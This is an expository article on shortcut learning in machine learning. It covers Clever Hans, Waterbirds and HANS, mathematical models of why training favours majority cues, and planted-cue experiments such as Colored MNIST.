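# Shortcut learning when minority subgroups reverse a learned concept's signal

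## What it means for a subgroup to reverse a signal

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him around Germany in the early 1900s. When someone asked for a sum, Hans would tap a hoof and stop at the right number. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen people, including a veterinarian, a circus manager and several schoolteachers, looked for trickery and found none. There was no trickery, but Hans could not add. Questioners tended to bend forward a little to watch his hoof, and Hans kept tapping until they straightened up, which they did when the count reached the number they expected.

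Machine learning has a similar problem. A model can score well on a test by using a feature that happens to accompany the right answer, without learning what makes the answer right. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech datasets, calls this the Clever Hans effect; a closely related and more common term is shortcut learning. When the feature indicates the opposite of the right answer, the model gives that opposite answer. If such inputs are rare, its average score barely changes.

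### The test that exposed the horse

Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) describes two sorts of experiment on a horse named Hans. The first sort removed the questioner's signals. Wearing large blinders, Hans answered 6% of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders throughout, so discomfort does not explain the difference. In other trials, Hans had to tap the number on a card in front of him. He was correct in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew the number, and in 98% of 42 when the questioner knew it.

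So Hans needed something from the questioner. On a generous reading, he could still count perfectly well, but only when he could see a familiar person.

In a second experiment, Pfungst still gave the signal, but at the wrong moment. He told Hans to tap 13, stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, did not move until 14, and got 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. By controlling his head movements, he could also get a "yes" and then a "no" to the same question. He once ran the test by accident when he meant to send Hans backward to the right but said "left", and Hans stepped to the right. Pfungst's book describes him drawing wrong answers from the horse on purpose, although some critics maintain that he never did.

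The answer 14 is more informative than an ordinary mistake. A horse that cannot add might tap any number, but if he taps 14 because the man beside him stood up at 14, his answer shows which rule he is using. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a post about her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, holds up Pfungst's work as a model for testing AI. She recommends designing control experiments for every other strategy that could have produced the behaviour, and she thinks AI evaluation largely ignores this principle.

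### Concept, cue, shortcut, slice

The *concept* is the rule the evaluator wants the model to learn, such as "this statement is true" or "this bird is a waterbird". A *cue* is a feature of the input that usually goes with the right answer but does not define it. For Hans, the concept was the sum and the cue was the questioner's posture. A *shortcut* is a rule that relies on a cue and works on common inputs without capturing the concept. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by their results, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions.

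Whether a feature counts as a cue depends on what the evaluator wants the model to do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as "spurious" if it links the answer to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task as intended. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. In bird photographs, the background is a cue if the task is to sort by species type, and the bird is a cue if the task is to sort by habitat. A correlation of any strength can be spurious, even a perfect one. A cue can come from careless sampling, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, but it can also reflect a real pattern. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a representative sample will contain that correlation.

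Bird photographs are the field's standard illustration because of a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by placing cut-out birds on new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Two possible answers and two possible backgrounds give four cells:

| | Cue: water background | Cue: land background |
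|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: waterbird** | Common case. Going by background gives "waterbird", which is right. | Reversed case. Going by background gives "landbird", which is wrong. |
| **Right answer: landbird** | Reversed case. Going by background gives "waterbird", which is wrong. | Common case. Going by background gives "landbird", which is right. |

In *common cases*, which make up most inputs, the shortcut and the concept give the same answer. In *reversed cases*, the shortcut gives the opposite of the right answer. Reversed cases need not be difficult in any other way. A sharp photograph of a duck on a lawn is a reversed case. A blurred photograph of a duck on a pond may be hard to classify, but it is a common case because the pond still indicates the right answer. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land.

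A *slice* is a defined subset of the test inputs whose score the evaluator reports separately, and *worst-slice accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among the slices tested. Sagawa and colleagues use the terms "group" and "worst-group accuracy", and they form one group for each combination of cue value and right answer, as in the grid above. The measure is limited to the slices that somebody thought to define.

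### Cue absent, cue reversed, input transformed

Pfungst's blinders and his mistimed signals correspond to different conditions, and a shortcut model fails differently in each.

If the cue is *absent*, or no longer carries information, the accuracy of a model that relies on it falls to chance. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing once the researchers controlled for location, because it had learned to use location instead of shape.

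If the cue is *reversed*, the same model does worse than chance. When every star is in a corner where moons appeared during training, and every moon is in a corner where stars appeared, a network that classifies by location will be wrong nearly every time, whereas random guessing would be wrong half the time.

Most models combine some grasp of the concept with some reliance on the cue. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested nearly the full set of conditions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 and Gemma 4, with extended reasoning off where possible. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages and added one sentence to each. Accuracy was 49.9% with an irrelevant filler sentence, 84.9% with a sentence stating that a subject expert had chosen the right option, and 30.0% when the expert had supposedly chosen a wrong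 one. When a model had answered a question correctly with no added sentence, the false expert claim moved it to the named wrong option 41.1% of the time. Some of this deference may be sensible, since an expert's opinion is evidence and nobody told the models that the claim was invented. But a test in which the expert was always right would have greatly overstated how well these models could answer the questions.

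The remaining condition is the *transformed case*, a familiar input altered so that the familiar answer or method no longer applies. Mitchell and her collaborator Martha Lewis studied letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what is the analogous change to pqrs?" An earlier study had reported that GPT-3 did about as well as people or better on a set of analogy tests that included these puzzles. Mitchell and Lewis rewrote the puzzles with a made-up alphabet, in which some letters swapped places or symbols replaced letters. If t no longer follows s in the new alphabet, the familiar answer, pqrt, is wrong. People solved the altered puzzles about as well as the originals, but the GPT models of the time did substantially worse.

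There is no general rule for how a model's score on altered cases should compare with chance. The alteration may change the right answer to its opposite or to one of many other answers, or it may only make the problem harder. A low score is therefore ambiguous until the evaluator counts how many of the wrong answers match the right answer to the original case.

### Cue reversal and rule reversal

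An answer can come out opposite to the usual signal in two ways, and they call for different behaviour from the model.

In *cue reversal* the concept stays the same and the cue's correlation with the right answer changes sign. The duck on the lawn is still a duck. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a useful way to see what the cue does to a prediction. They split the input into core features, which carry the label, and attributes such as the background. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a label given the input is then a product of three factors: how strongly the core features point to the label, how common the label is, and a term for the attribute,

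P(attribute | label, core) / P(attribute | core).

In data where waterbirds usually appear over water, this last factor is above 1 for the label "waterbird" when the background is water, which pushes the prediction towards that label. When the same bird appears over land, the factor is below 1 and pushes the prediction away. If the core features fully determined the label, the factor would be exactly 1 and the background would have no effect. A cue therefore influences the prediction when the core features leave some doubt about the label, and a model can learn to use the cue just by fitting its training data accurately.

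In *rule reversal* a context marker makes the same content call for the opposite answer. The word "not" is the plainest example. Let *c* be the content, with *c* = +1 for "Oslo is in Norway" and *c* = −1 for "Oslo is in Peru". Let *s* be +1 in common cases, where the sentence stands as it is, and −1 in reversed ones, where "not" goes in. The right answer to "is this statement true?" is

*y* = *c* × *s*.

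A model that uses only *c* predicts that *y* equals *c*. This is always right when *s* = +1 and always wrong on the reversed group, where *s* = −1 and *y* equals −*c*. If reversed cases make up 2% of the data, the model is still 98% accurate overall. A model that uses only the marker *s* is right half the time if true and false contents are equally common with and without "not". The marker improves accuracy only when combined with *c*, and only on the reversed 2% of the data.

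The scores look alike in the two situations, but the correct responses are opposites. Changing the background behind a duck doesn't change the right answer, while inserting "not" into a statement reverses it. Training a model to ignore backgrounds therefore solves Waterbirds, but training it to ignore "not" would make it fail at negation.

The same word can be both a shortcut cue and part of the meaning a model needs to learn, so a model can react strongly to negation without having learned what it does. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In MultiNLI, a large dataset for this task, words such as "never" and "nobody" appear disproportionately in contradictions, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever one appears. Sagawa and colleagues therefore treat negation words in MultiNLI as a cue.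 Their smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 examples, consists of sentence pairs that contain a negation word but in which one sentence still follows from the other.

### How the average ranks the wrong model first

Suppose 2% of inputs are reversed cases and an evaluator is choosing between two models. Model A relies on a shortcut and is right on 99% of common cases but only 5% of reversed ones. Model B has learned the concept, a little imperfectly, and is right on 97% of both.

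| | Common cases (98%) | Reversed cases (2%) | Overall | Worst slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 5% | 97.1% | 5% |
| Model B | 97% | 97% | 97.0% | 97% |

Model A's overall accuracy is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.9712. On 10,000 inputs, it makes 98 errors on the 9,800 common cases and 190 on the 200 reversed ones, for a total of 288. Model B makes 294 errors on the common cases and 6 on the reversed ones, for a total of 300. Ranking by average accuracy therefore favors Model A, which makes 12 fewer errors overall but is wrong on 95% of the reversed cases.

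That ranking depends on reversed cases making up only 2% of inputs. The two models are equally accurate when the share reaches about 2.1%, and beyond that Model B leads. At 10%, Model A's accuracy falls to 89.6% while Model B's is still 97%. So if users send the model more reversed cases than the test contained, or if someone deliberately looks for them, the test score doesn't predict how well the model will do.

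The numbers are invented but plausible. Yang and colleagues assembled twelve datasets of images, text and medical records, and in six of them the smallest subgroup makes up between 0.2% and 1.2% of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues got a very similar pair of models on Waterbirds by training one network in the standard way, to minimise average error, and another to minimise error on whichever group was doing worst, stopping both early. The standard network had slightly higher average accuracy, 93.8% against 93.2%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%, compared with 86.0% for the other network.

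### Why a random held-out split does not help

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to set aside a random part of the data before training and test on that. This detects a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split leaves the cue with the same correlation in the test set as in the training set. In the worked example, the held-out data are again about 98% common cases, and Model A again scores higher. Collecting more test data of the same sort would only make the estimate of 97.1% more precise.

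The star and moon pictures are even harder to evaluate than Waterbirds because they include no reversed cases. Geirhos and colleagues point out that at least three rules solve them: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three do well on any test set with the same distribution as the training set, so a score on such a test can't show which rule a model learned. An evaluator can find the reversed cases in Waterbirds by labeling the backgrounds and then score them separately, but would have to create new star and moon pictures to get any.

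The split misleads developers as well as evaluators, because developers use held-out scores to decide which version of a model to keep. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which selecting models by average validation accuracy, without group labels, reduced worst-group accuracy by over 20%. This effect adds to any bias toward the majority rule that comes from training itself.

### What a below-chance score gives away

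A merely low score on reversed cases can have many causes, such as hard items, a generally weak model, or guessing. A score well below chance rules most of these out, because guessing on a two-way question is still right about half the time. To be wrong much more often than that, the model has to be using something systematically connected to the right answer and treating it as evidence for the wrong one.

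Suppose a model follows the cue on a share *r* of inputs and applies the concept to the rest with accuracy *k*, where *k* is at least one half. Following the cue is always wrong on reversed cases, so the model's score there is (1 − *r*) × *k*. A score of 50% fits both a model that ignores the cue and guesses (*r* = 0, *k* = 0.5) and a model that knows the concept perfectly but follows the cue half the time (*r* = 0.5, *k* = 1). Model A's score of 5% means that *r* is between 0.90 and 0.95. Real models are surely less uniform than this, and may follow a cue on some kinds of input and not on others, but a score near zero leaves little room for such variation.

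Near-zero scores can also have more ordinary explanations. The slice's labels may be reversed, the slice may be so small that chance could produce the result, or the items may mislead everyone. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) addressed these explanations in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, probably the clearest demonstration of the pattern. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI assume one sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the same words. This rule gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when the first is "The actor was paid by the judge". To test this, they generated HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which supported this rule or one of two narrower versions of it and half of which contradicted it.

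BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS it scored 95% to 99% where the rules gave the right answer and 4% to 16% where they gave the wrong one, with chance at 50%. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they scored about the same on pairs where the second sentence followed (75%) and pairs where it did not (77%). Three annotators with training in linguistics averaged 97%. The human results make the BERT result convincing because they show that the answer key was sound and that whatever made the items difficult for people did not push them toward one answer.

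Accuracy alone reveals less when there are more than two possible answers. Hans could have tapped almost any number, so his chance score was already close to zero and his actual score could hardly fall below it. The particular wrong number he tapped revealed the shortcut. Wrong answers on a multiple-choice test can be checked the same way. When Ravikiran and Vohra's invented expert endorsed a wrong option, the models chose that option in 52.4% of their valid answers.

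## Mathematical models of why training favours the majority rule

In the worked example, Model A relied on a shortcut but made fewer errors overall than Model B, which had learned the concept. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training data (more exactly, to reduce a smooth penalty called the loss), so it can easily produce something like Model A. Researchers have built small mathematical models to work out when this happens. In the simplest of these, the concept is visible only through a noisy signal, and relying on the shortcut produces fewer errors. In others, the signal is perfect, but a network takes longer to learn it than the shortcut.

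### A noisy signal against a shortcut

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, describes a classifier with only two inputs. ("OOD" is short for out-of-distribution, meaning data unlike the training data.) The right answer, *Y*, is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and so is each input:

- *Z*, the invariant signal, carries the concept. It matches *Y* with probability (1 + γ)/2 in every population.
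- *S*, the cue, matches *Y* with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and ρ can differ from one population to another.

Both γ and ρ are correlations. A value of 1 means the input always matches the right answer, 0 means it is no better than chance, and −1 means it always indicates the opposite answer. The errors in *Z* and *S* are independent. Li sets γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, so in training *Z* is right 77.5% of the time and *S* is right 90% of the time. *Z* can be thought of as the bird, as far as a network can make it out, and *S* as the background.

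The classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum, *w_Z* *Z* + *w_S* *S*. If both weights are positive, their relative size matters only when the two inputs disagree, in which case the output matches the input with the larger weight.

Li fits the weights by logistic regression, whose loss is small for confident right answers and large for confident wrong ones, with a "ridge" penalty that keeps the weights from growing without limit. Suppose *w_Z* is larger than *w_S*, and swap the two. The loss *L* before the swap exceeds the loss after it by

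*L*(*w_Z*, *w_S*) − *L*(*w_S*, *w_Z*) = ½ (ρ_train − γ)(*w_Z* − *w_S*).

If ρ_train is above γ, the right-hand side is positive, and the swap lowers the loss without changing the ridge penalty, which depends only on the sum of the squared weights. A solution that puts more weight on *Z* therefore can't be optimal. Li proves that the larger weight switches from *Z* to *S* exactly at ρ_train = γ. Above that threshold, the trained classifier outputs the value of *S* regardless of *Z*.

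On the training data, no rule based on these two inputs has a higher average accuracy than following *S*, because the inputs disagree on 28% of cases and *S* is right in 72% of those. More data of the same kind makes a learner more certain to choose this shortcut. A learner that chooses between "answer *Z*" and "answer *S*" by counting errors on *n* training examples picks *S* with probability at least 1 − exp(−*n*(ρ_train − γ)²/8). With 600 examples in Li's setting, this bound is just over 99%.

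Whether the switch does any harm depends on a separate number, the cue's correlation in the population where someone uses the classifier. The shortcut's error rate there exceeds the invariant rule's by (γ − ρ_test)/2, which is positive only if ρ_test is below γ. Li keeps the training data fixed and tries two test populations:

| Population | Cue's correlation | Errors, shortcut | Errors, invariant rule |
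|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +0.80 | 10% | 22.5% |
| Test, cue mostly reversed | −0.30 | 65% | 22.5% |
| Test, cue slightly weaker | +0.70 | 15% | 22.5% |

The same shortcut classifier does worse than guessing in one test population and better than the invariant rule in the other. At ρ_test = 0.20, it errs on 40% of inputs, which is better than chance but much worse than the invariant rule's 22.5%. Its average accuracy falls below chance only when ρ_test is negative.

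A classifier can rely on a shortcut without its average score suffering, so a good score in a new population doesn't show that it has stopped using the shortcut. "Harm" in this mathematical model means harm to the average. At ρ_test = +0.70, the classifier is still wrong on every reversed case, and those cases are 15% of the population.

### How many reversed cases it takes

Li's threshold becomes easier to use when restated as a share of the training set. Let λ be the share of reversed cases, in which *S* is the opposite of *Y*. The cue matches the right answer on the remaining 1 − λ, so

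ρ_train = (1 − λ) − λ = 1 − 2λ.

Let ε be the error rate of the invariant signal. By the same arithmetic, γ = 1 − 2ε. The condition ρ_train > γ then reduces to

λ < ε.

Training that minimises errors favours the shortcut whenever reversed cases are rarer than the invariant signal's own errors. In Li's setting, reversed cases make up 10% of the training data and the invariant signal is wrong 22.5% of the time, so a developer would have to more than double the share of reversed cases for training to favour the concept. In the worked example, reversed cases made up 2%. A pure shortcut, right on every common case and wrong on every reversed one, would therefore have had a 2% error rate, compared with 3% for Model B. Training that minimised errors would have favoured the shortcut, even though most evaluators would want Model B's 97% accuracy on every slice.

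This is perhaps the most useful result in the theory, but it depends on some convenient assumptions. The switch is all-or-nothing because each input takes only two values, so every appearance of *Z* is equally reliable. Real inputs vary in clarity, and a network can rely on the bird in a sharp photograph and on the background in a blurred one. Li also assumes that the errors of the two signals are independent, but they may be linked.

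### The puzzle of the perfect signal

Li also proves that if *Z* is always right, so that ε is zero, the shortcut's weight *w_S* stays below *w_Z* however small the share of reversed cases. The shortcut still gets some weight, because using any positive correlation in training lowers the loss a little. On a reversed case, the classifier's *margin* (its score multiplied by the right answer, which is positive when the classifier is correct) falls from *w_Z* + *w_S* to *w_Z* − *w_S*, so the classifier is less confident but still right.

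Networks fail on Waterbirds even though the species determines the label regardless of the background. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) considered only tasks where the concept was fully predictive and easy to separate with a linear boundary. They found two reasons why training could still make a network rely on the cue.

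One reason training favours the majority rule is called *geometric skew*. Consider the classifier that gets every training example right by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights, which gradient descent on such data eventually reaches. On images of digits, the weights needed to do this from the concept alone grow with the number of examples, probably because a larger set contains more unusual ones. Fitting only a small group of reversed cases from the concept needs only small weights. The classifier therefore keeps its weights smaller by using the cue for the majority and adding just enough of the concept to fit the few reversed cases in the training set. It makes no training errors. As the reversed group shrinks, however, the weight on the cue rises until flipping the cue changes a margin of about 1 to about −1, and the classifier gets new reversed cases wrong.

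*Statistical skew* is an effect of limited training time. At the start of training, every example affects the weights about equally, so the cue gains weight in proportion to how far common cases outnumber reversed ones. Later updates can remove that weight, but they shrink as the loss falls, so the cue's influence relative to the concept's declines only as 1/ln *t* with training time *t*. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for instance from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect by copying the common cases in a balanced dataset until they outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. Copying leaves the data's geometry unchanged, but networks trained on the skewed set were more vulnerable when the cue shifted.

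### A concept that is harder to compute

In these tasks the concept was as simple in form as the cue, but often the concept is more complex. Recognising a lawn takes little more than colour, while recognising a duck takes a combination of features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses the simplest concept that requires a combination.

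Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The right answer is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a function called exclusive-or (XOR). The third number is the cue, which equals the right answer except on a share λ of inputs. The other numbers are random. Together, the first two numbers determine the answer without noise, but neither is useful alone. If the first is +1, for example, the answer is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. The cue is useful without being combined with any other number.

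The learner is a small neural network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, sets the sum to zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, updates all the weights using a new batch of examples at each step, so memorising earlier examples isn't enough. LaBonte and Muthukumar track how much of each neuron's weight lies along the cue and how much lies along the XOR signal.

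At the start of training, some neurons have an output weight whose sign conflicts with that of their weight on the cue, but the signs come to match within a few steps. The cue's weight then grows exponentially. The XOR signal grows at a similar percentage rate, but its initial extra push is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, so it barely grows overall. By the end of this exponential phase, the network already outputs the cue's value on nearly every input.

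In the last phase, which takes up most of the training, the network's accuracy on the common cases slows its learning of the XOR pattern. These cases also contain the pattern and could in principle teach it, but the network already answers them correctly and with growing confidence, so they produce almost no loss and almost no updates. Only the reversed cases still carry a large loss, and there are very few of them. Increasing margins on the common cases exponentially suppress the growth of the XOR signal. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes a similar split in a different model, where the majority's margins rise and then level off, while the minority's can first fall and then begin to rise if the cue is strong.

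LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as *d* grows, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on common cases and to 0 on reversed cases. This holds after about as much training as would be enough to learn XOR if the cue were absent. When the initial weights are very small, the proof also covers far more data than that, and the network still doesn't learn the concept.

The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so the share of reversed cases has to shrink towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. This bound falls slowly, from about 0.22 at *d* = 100 to about 0.07 at *d* = 1,000,000. But "much smaller" describes the limit as *d* grows, and the theorem gives no cut-off for λ at any particular *d*.

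### When the reversed share stays constant

Many datasets have a share of reversed cases that is small but fixed, and there the result may be different. In the last phase the cue's weight grows in proportion to

1 − λ − ψ(γ̄),

where γ̄ is the average size of the margins and ψ converts a margin into a probability. (This γ̄ has nothing to do with Li's γ.) Growth stops when ψ(γ̄) = 1 − λ. With 10% reversed cases, that is the point where the network puts 90% probability on the cue's answer, which is exactly how often the cue is right. If the weight overshoots, it starts to fall, the suppression weakens, and the XOR signal has a chance to grow.

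The simulations fit this account. With 100 dimensions and a 10% reversed share, the cue dominated throughout training. At larger shares, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, and with enough reversed cases the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary. Their supporting proof covers an idealised version with a single neuron, in which the signal grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), or about 0.40 for a 10% reversed share and 0.09 for a 1% share. Learning the concept would therefore take more than four times as long if reversed cases were ten times rarer.

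Earlier experiments support this. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on parity functions, which extend XOR to more than two inputs, with a simpler parity function as the cue. With unlimited fresh examples, the networks eventually learned the concept perfectly, even when the cue agreed with it 99% of the time. Strengthening the cue had little effect on how long this took up to a threshold, beyond which the time rose abruptly. When data were limited, slower learning of the concept was associated with worse final performance.

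Both teams found that some neurons specialise in the cue and others in the concept, and that the shortcut survives in the cue's neurons after the network has learned the concept. A network that has learned to answer reversed cases correctly may therefore still contain a working shortcut. As Qiu and colleagues argue, this would explain why retraining only the last layer on balanced data often helps: it reduces the influence of the cue's neurons and leaves the rest alone.

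Larger networks can also take a long time to reach a solution that fits the full data. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) prove for a broad class of loss functions that when the minority contributes little to the loss, each solution for the full data lies close to one that fits the majority alone. Training can take a long time to reach this majority-only solution and often takes much longer to leave it, because the updates near it are tiny. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the majority only and then continued on the full data, of which the minority was about 3%. The network needed 469 further epochs (passes through the data) on average to reach the full-data solution, although the weights of the two solutions differed by only 0.6% in relative size. The minority in this work can be any small group with its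 own features and need not consist of reversed cases.

### A noisy concept or a complex one

A network can thus fail on reversed cases because the evidence for the concept is unreliable or because the concept takes longer to compute. If the evidence is unreliable, further training on the same distribution does not help, because the shortcut is the most accurate rule available. More training may be enough for a concept that takes longer to compute, provided that reversed cases are not too rare.

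Adding reversed cases to the training data helps in both models, but not equally. If half the training cases in Li's model are reversed, the cue becomes useless and the classifier switches to *Z*, but it still errs on 22.5% of inputs. Only a clearer signal, such as a sharper image or a better sensor, would lower that error rate. In the XOR model the concept has no error floor, so a network that learns it can reach 100% accuracy on both groups.

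Real tasks presumably mix the two. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) studies an intermediate case, in which a two-layer network learns from data where the concept and the cue are both simple directions but vary by different amounts. Each feature has a noise-to-signal ratio, which is its variation divided by its size. Early in training, the cue's contribution to the output grows in proportion to how much more often it appears with one label than with the other. Soon afterwards, on common cases, the concept's contribution is at most about √2 times the cue's ratio divided by the concept's ratio. If the cue's ratio is a tenth of the concept's, that bound is about 0.14, on a scale where the right answers are +1 and −1. The concept's contribution can be this small even if the concept predicts the label better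 than the cue does. Li's threshold would miss such a case because it compares only accuracies. The result covers only the early part of training.

### When each group has its own rule

So far the right rule has been the same for everyone, and only the cue has changed. In rule reversal, the right answer is *y* = *c* × *s*, where *c* is the content and *s* is a marker such as "not". This is XOR again, apart from a sign.

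A linear classifier, which outputs the sign of *w_c* *c* + *w_s* *s* + *b*, can't compute this. To classify both kinds of true statement correctly ("Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is not in Peru"), it needs *w_c* + *w_s* + *b* > 0 and −*w_c* − *w_s* + *b* > 0, which add up to *b* > 0. For both kinds of false statement, it needs −*w_c* + *w_s* + *b* < 0 and *w_c* − *w_s* + *b* < 0, which add up to *b* < 0. Both can't hold, so it can classify at most three of the four kinds correctly. If 2% of statements are negated and half of those are true, it can reach 99% accuracy by classifying plain statements correctly and labelling every negated statement false. It is then wrong on every true negated statement, though it can look as though it has learned something about negation.

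In *Bias-inducing geometries*, Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022) study a more general version, which they call the teacher-mixture model. The data form two overlapping clouds of points, one for each group, and each group has its own linear labelling rule, or "teacher". A single linear classifier, the "student", learns from both groups' labels. Their running example is a drug trial with few women, where the rule for who benefits differs somewhat between women and men.

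If the two rules differ, one linear student can't be perfect on both groups, and training produces a compromise that favours the larger group. In the extreme case, the rules are exact opposites and both clouds have the same centre, so an input's position doesn't indicate its group. Every answer that matches one teacher's then contradicts the other's, so the student's accuracies on the two groups add up to 100%, however much data it is trained on. For example, a student with 98% accuracy on the majority has 2% accuracy on the minority.

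Accuracy can also differ between the groups when both follow the same rule and the student could learn it, especially if data are scarce and group membership correlates with the label. Equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy either, because a group whose members vary more may need more examples. Training a separate classifier on each group tends to hurt the smaller group when the rules are similar, because its classifier can't learn from the larger group's data. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues propose training one classifier per group with a penalty that pulls their weights together. If the rules are exact opposites, this penalty would pull the weights in the wrong direction.

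A network with a hidden layer can represent *c* × *s*, so whether it learns the reversed rule depends on training, not capacity. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem doesn't directly cover negation, because their cue is a separate input, whereas in negation the content is both the cue and half of the concept. The difficulty is similar, though, because the marker is useful only in combination with the content.

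### How the favoured group changes during training

Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, solve the teacher-mixture model for every moment of training, using a linear student, squared error, and a new example at each step. In their first case, one of cue reversal, both groups follow the same rule, but knowing which cloud a point belongs to is enough to classify 90% of points correctly. The student learns this cue on a timescale of 1/(η(*v* + Δ)) and the true rule on a timescale of 1/(ηΔ), where η is the learning rate, *v* measures the distance between the clouds, and Δ measures their spread. With their values of η = 0.5, *v* = 16 and Δ = 0.1, these timescales are about 0.12 and 20. Time is the number of examples divided by the number of dimensions, so in 1,000 dimensions the student would learn the cue after roughly 124 examples and need about 20,000 to replace it with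 the rule. The student eventually learns the rule because the rule is linear and a linear student can represent it.

When the two groups have different rules, the student cannot fit both perfectly, and the group with the lower loss can change more than once during training. In one example, the larger group has three quarters of the data and the smaller group has five times the variance. The larger group has the lower loss at first because the student can exploit the imbalance in its labels. The smaller group then overtakes it because points that lie further out produce larger updates. The larger group eventually has the lower loss again, because the final ranking depends on each group's share of the data multiplied by its standard deviation, which is 0.24 for the larger group and 0.18 for the smaller.

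Jain and colleagues also saw such crossings in small networks trained on images. When they varied the two groups' shares in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the learning curves nearly coincided for most of training and separated only late. A gap measured halfway through training can therefore differ from the final model's gap in size and even in direction. This also complicates methods that train a model briefly and treat its early mistakes as minority examples.

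### From small models to large networks

The modeller chooses the value of every quantity in these models. In a large network, nobody knows γ, which describes how reliably the network can extract the concept from its input. It depends on the architecture and earlier training as well as the data, and it may rise as the network learns. The share of reversed cases is just as hard to measure for a language model, because its training text contains countless overlapping cues. The inequality λ < ε explains how training can favour a shortcut, but no one can evaluate it for a deployed chatbot.

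The proofs also apply only to narrow settings. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that theirs assumes two layers, inputs of +1 and −1, fresh examples at every step, and one signal and one cue. Li warns against using the two-input model as a substitute for empirical testing. Nagarajan and colleagues found two kinds of failure in about the easiest tasks they could devise, and expected many more in deep networks.

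The order in which a network learns patterns may depend on the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates. In simple linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) contrasts this with spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the newer optimiser Muon that learns all the patterns at the same speed. If networks learn the shortcut early because gradient descent learns stronger patterns first, theorems about SGD may not apply to networks trained with other optimisers.

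Even the advice to train longer may fail. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia, a family of language models, at points throughout training, using sentences that reveal assumptions about gender and occupation. Biases sometimes appeared suddenly, and the model with 6.9 billion parameters made more assumptions about gender than the one with 160 million. Stopping the larger model's training early would have improved the paper's fairness measure by 92.5% and reduced accuracy on a standard word-prediction test by 1.7%. In the XOR model, by contrast, the reversed cases recover late, if at all, so stopping early would only leave the model relying on the shortcut.

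## Training experiments with planted shortcuts

In a real dataset, nobody knows how rare the reversed cases are or how noisy the concept's own signal is, so researchers plant the cue themselves. They choose a concept and a cue, decide how often the two agree in the training data, train an ordinary network, and test it on inputs where the two disagree. In the Waterbirds grid, they train mostly or entirely on one diagonal (waterbirds over water, landbirds over land) and test on the other. Because they can vary the cue's strength while holding everything else fixed, they can attribute a change in the network's behaviour to the cue.

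### Coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) turned MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, into a test for shortcuts called Colored MNIST by colouring each digit red or green. The network has to decide whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). *Fishr* (2021), which uses the same test, reports how often shape and colour match the label. A random 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that relies on the digit's shape has an expected accuracy of 75%. Colour matches the label on 90% of images in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but on only 10% of the test images.

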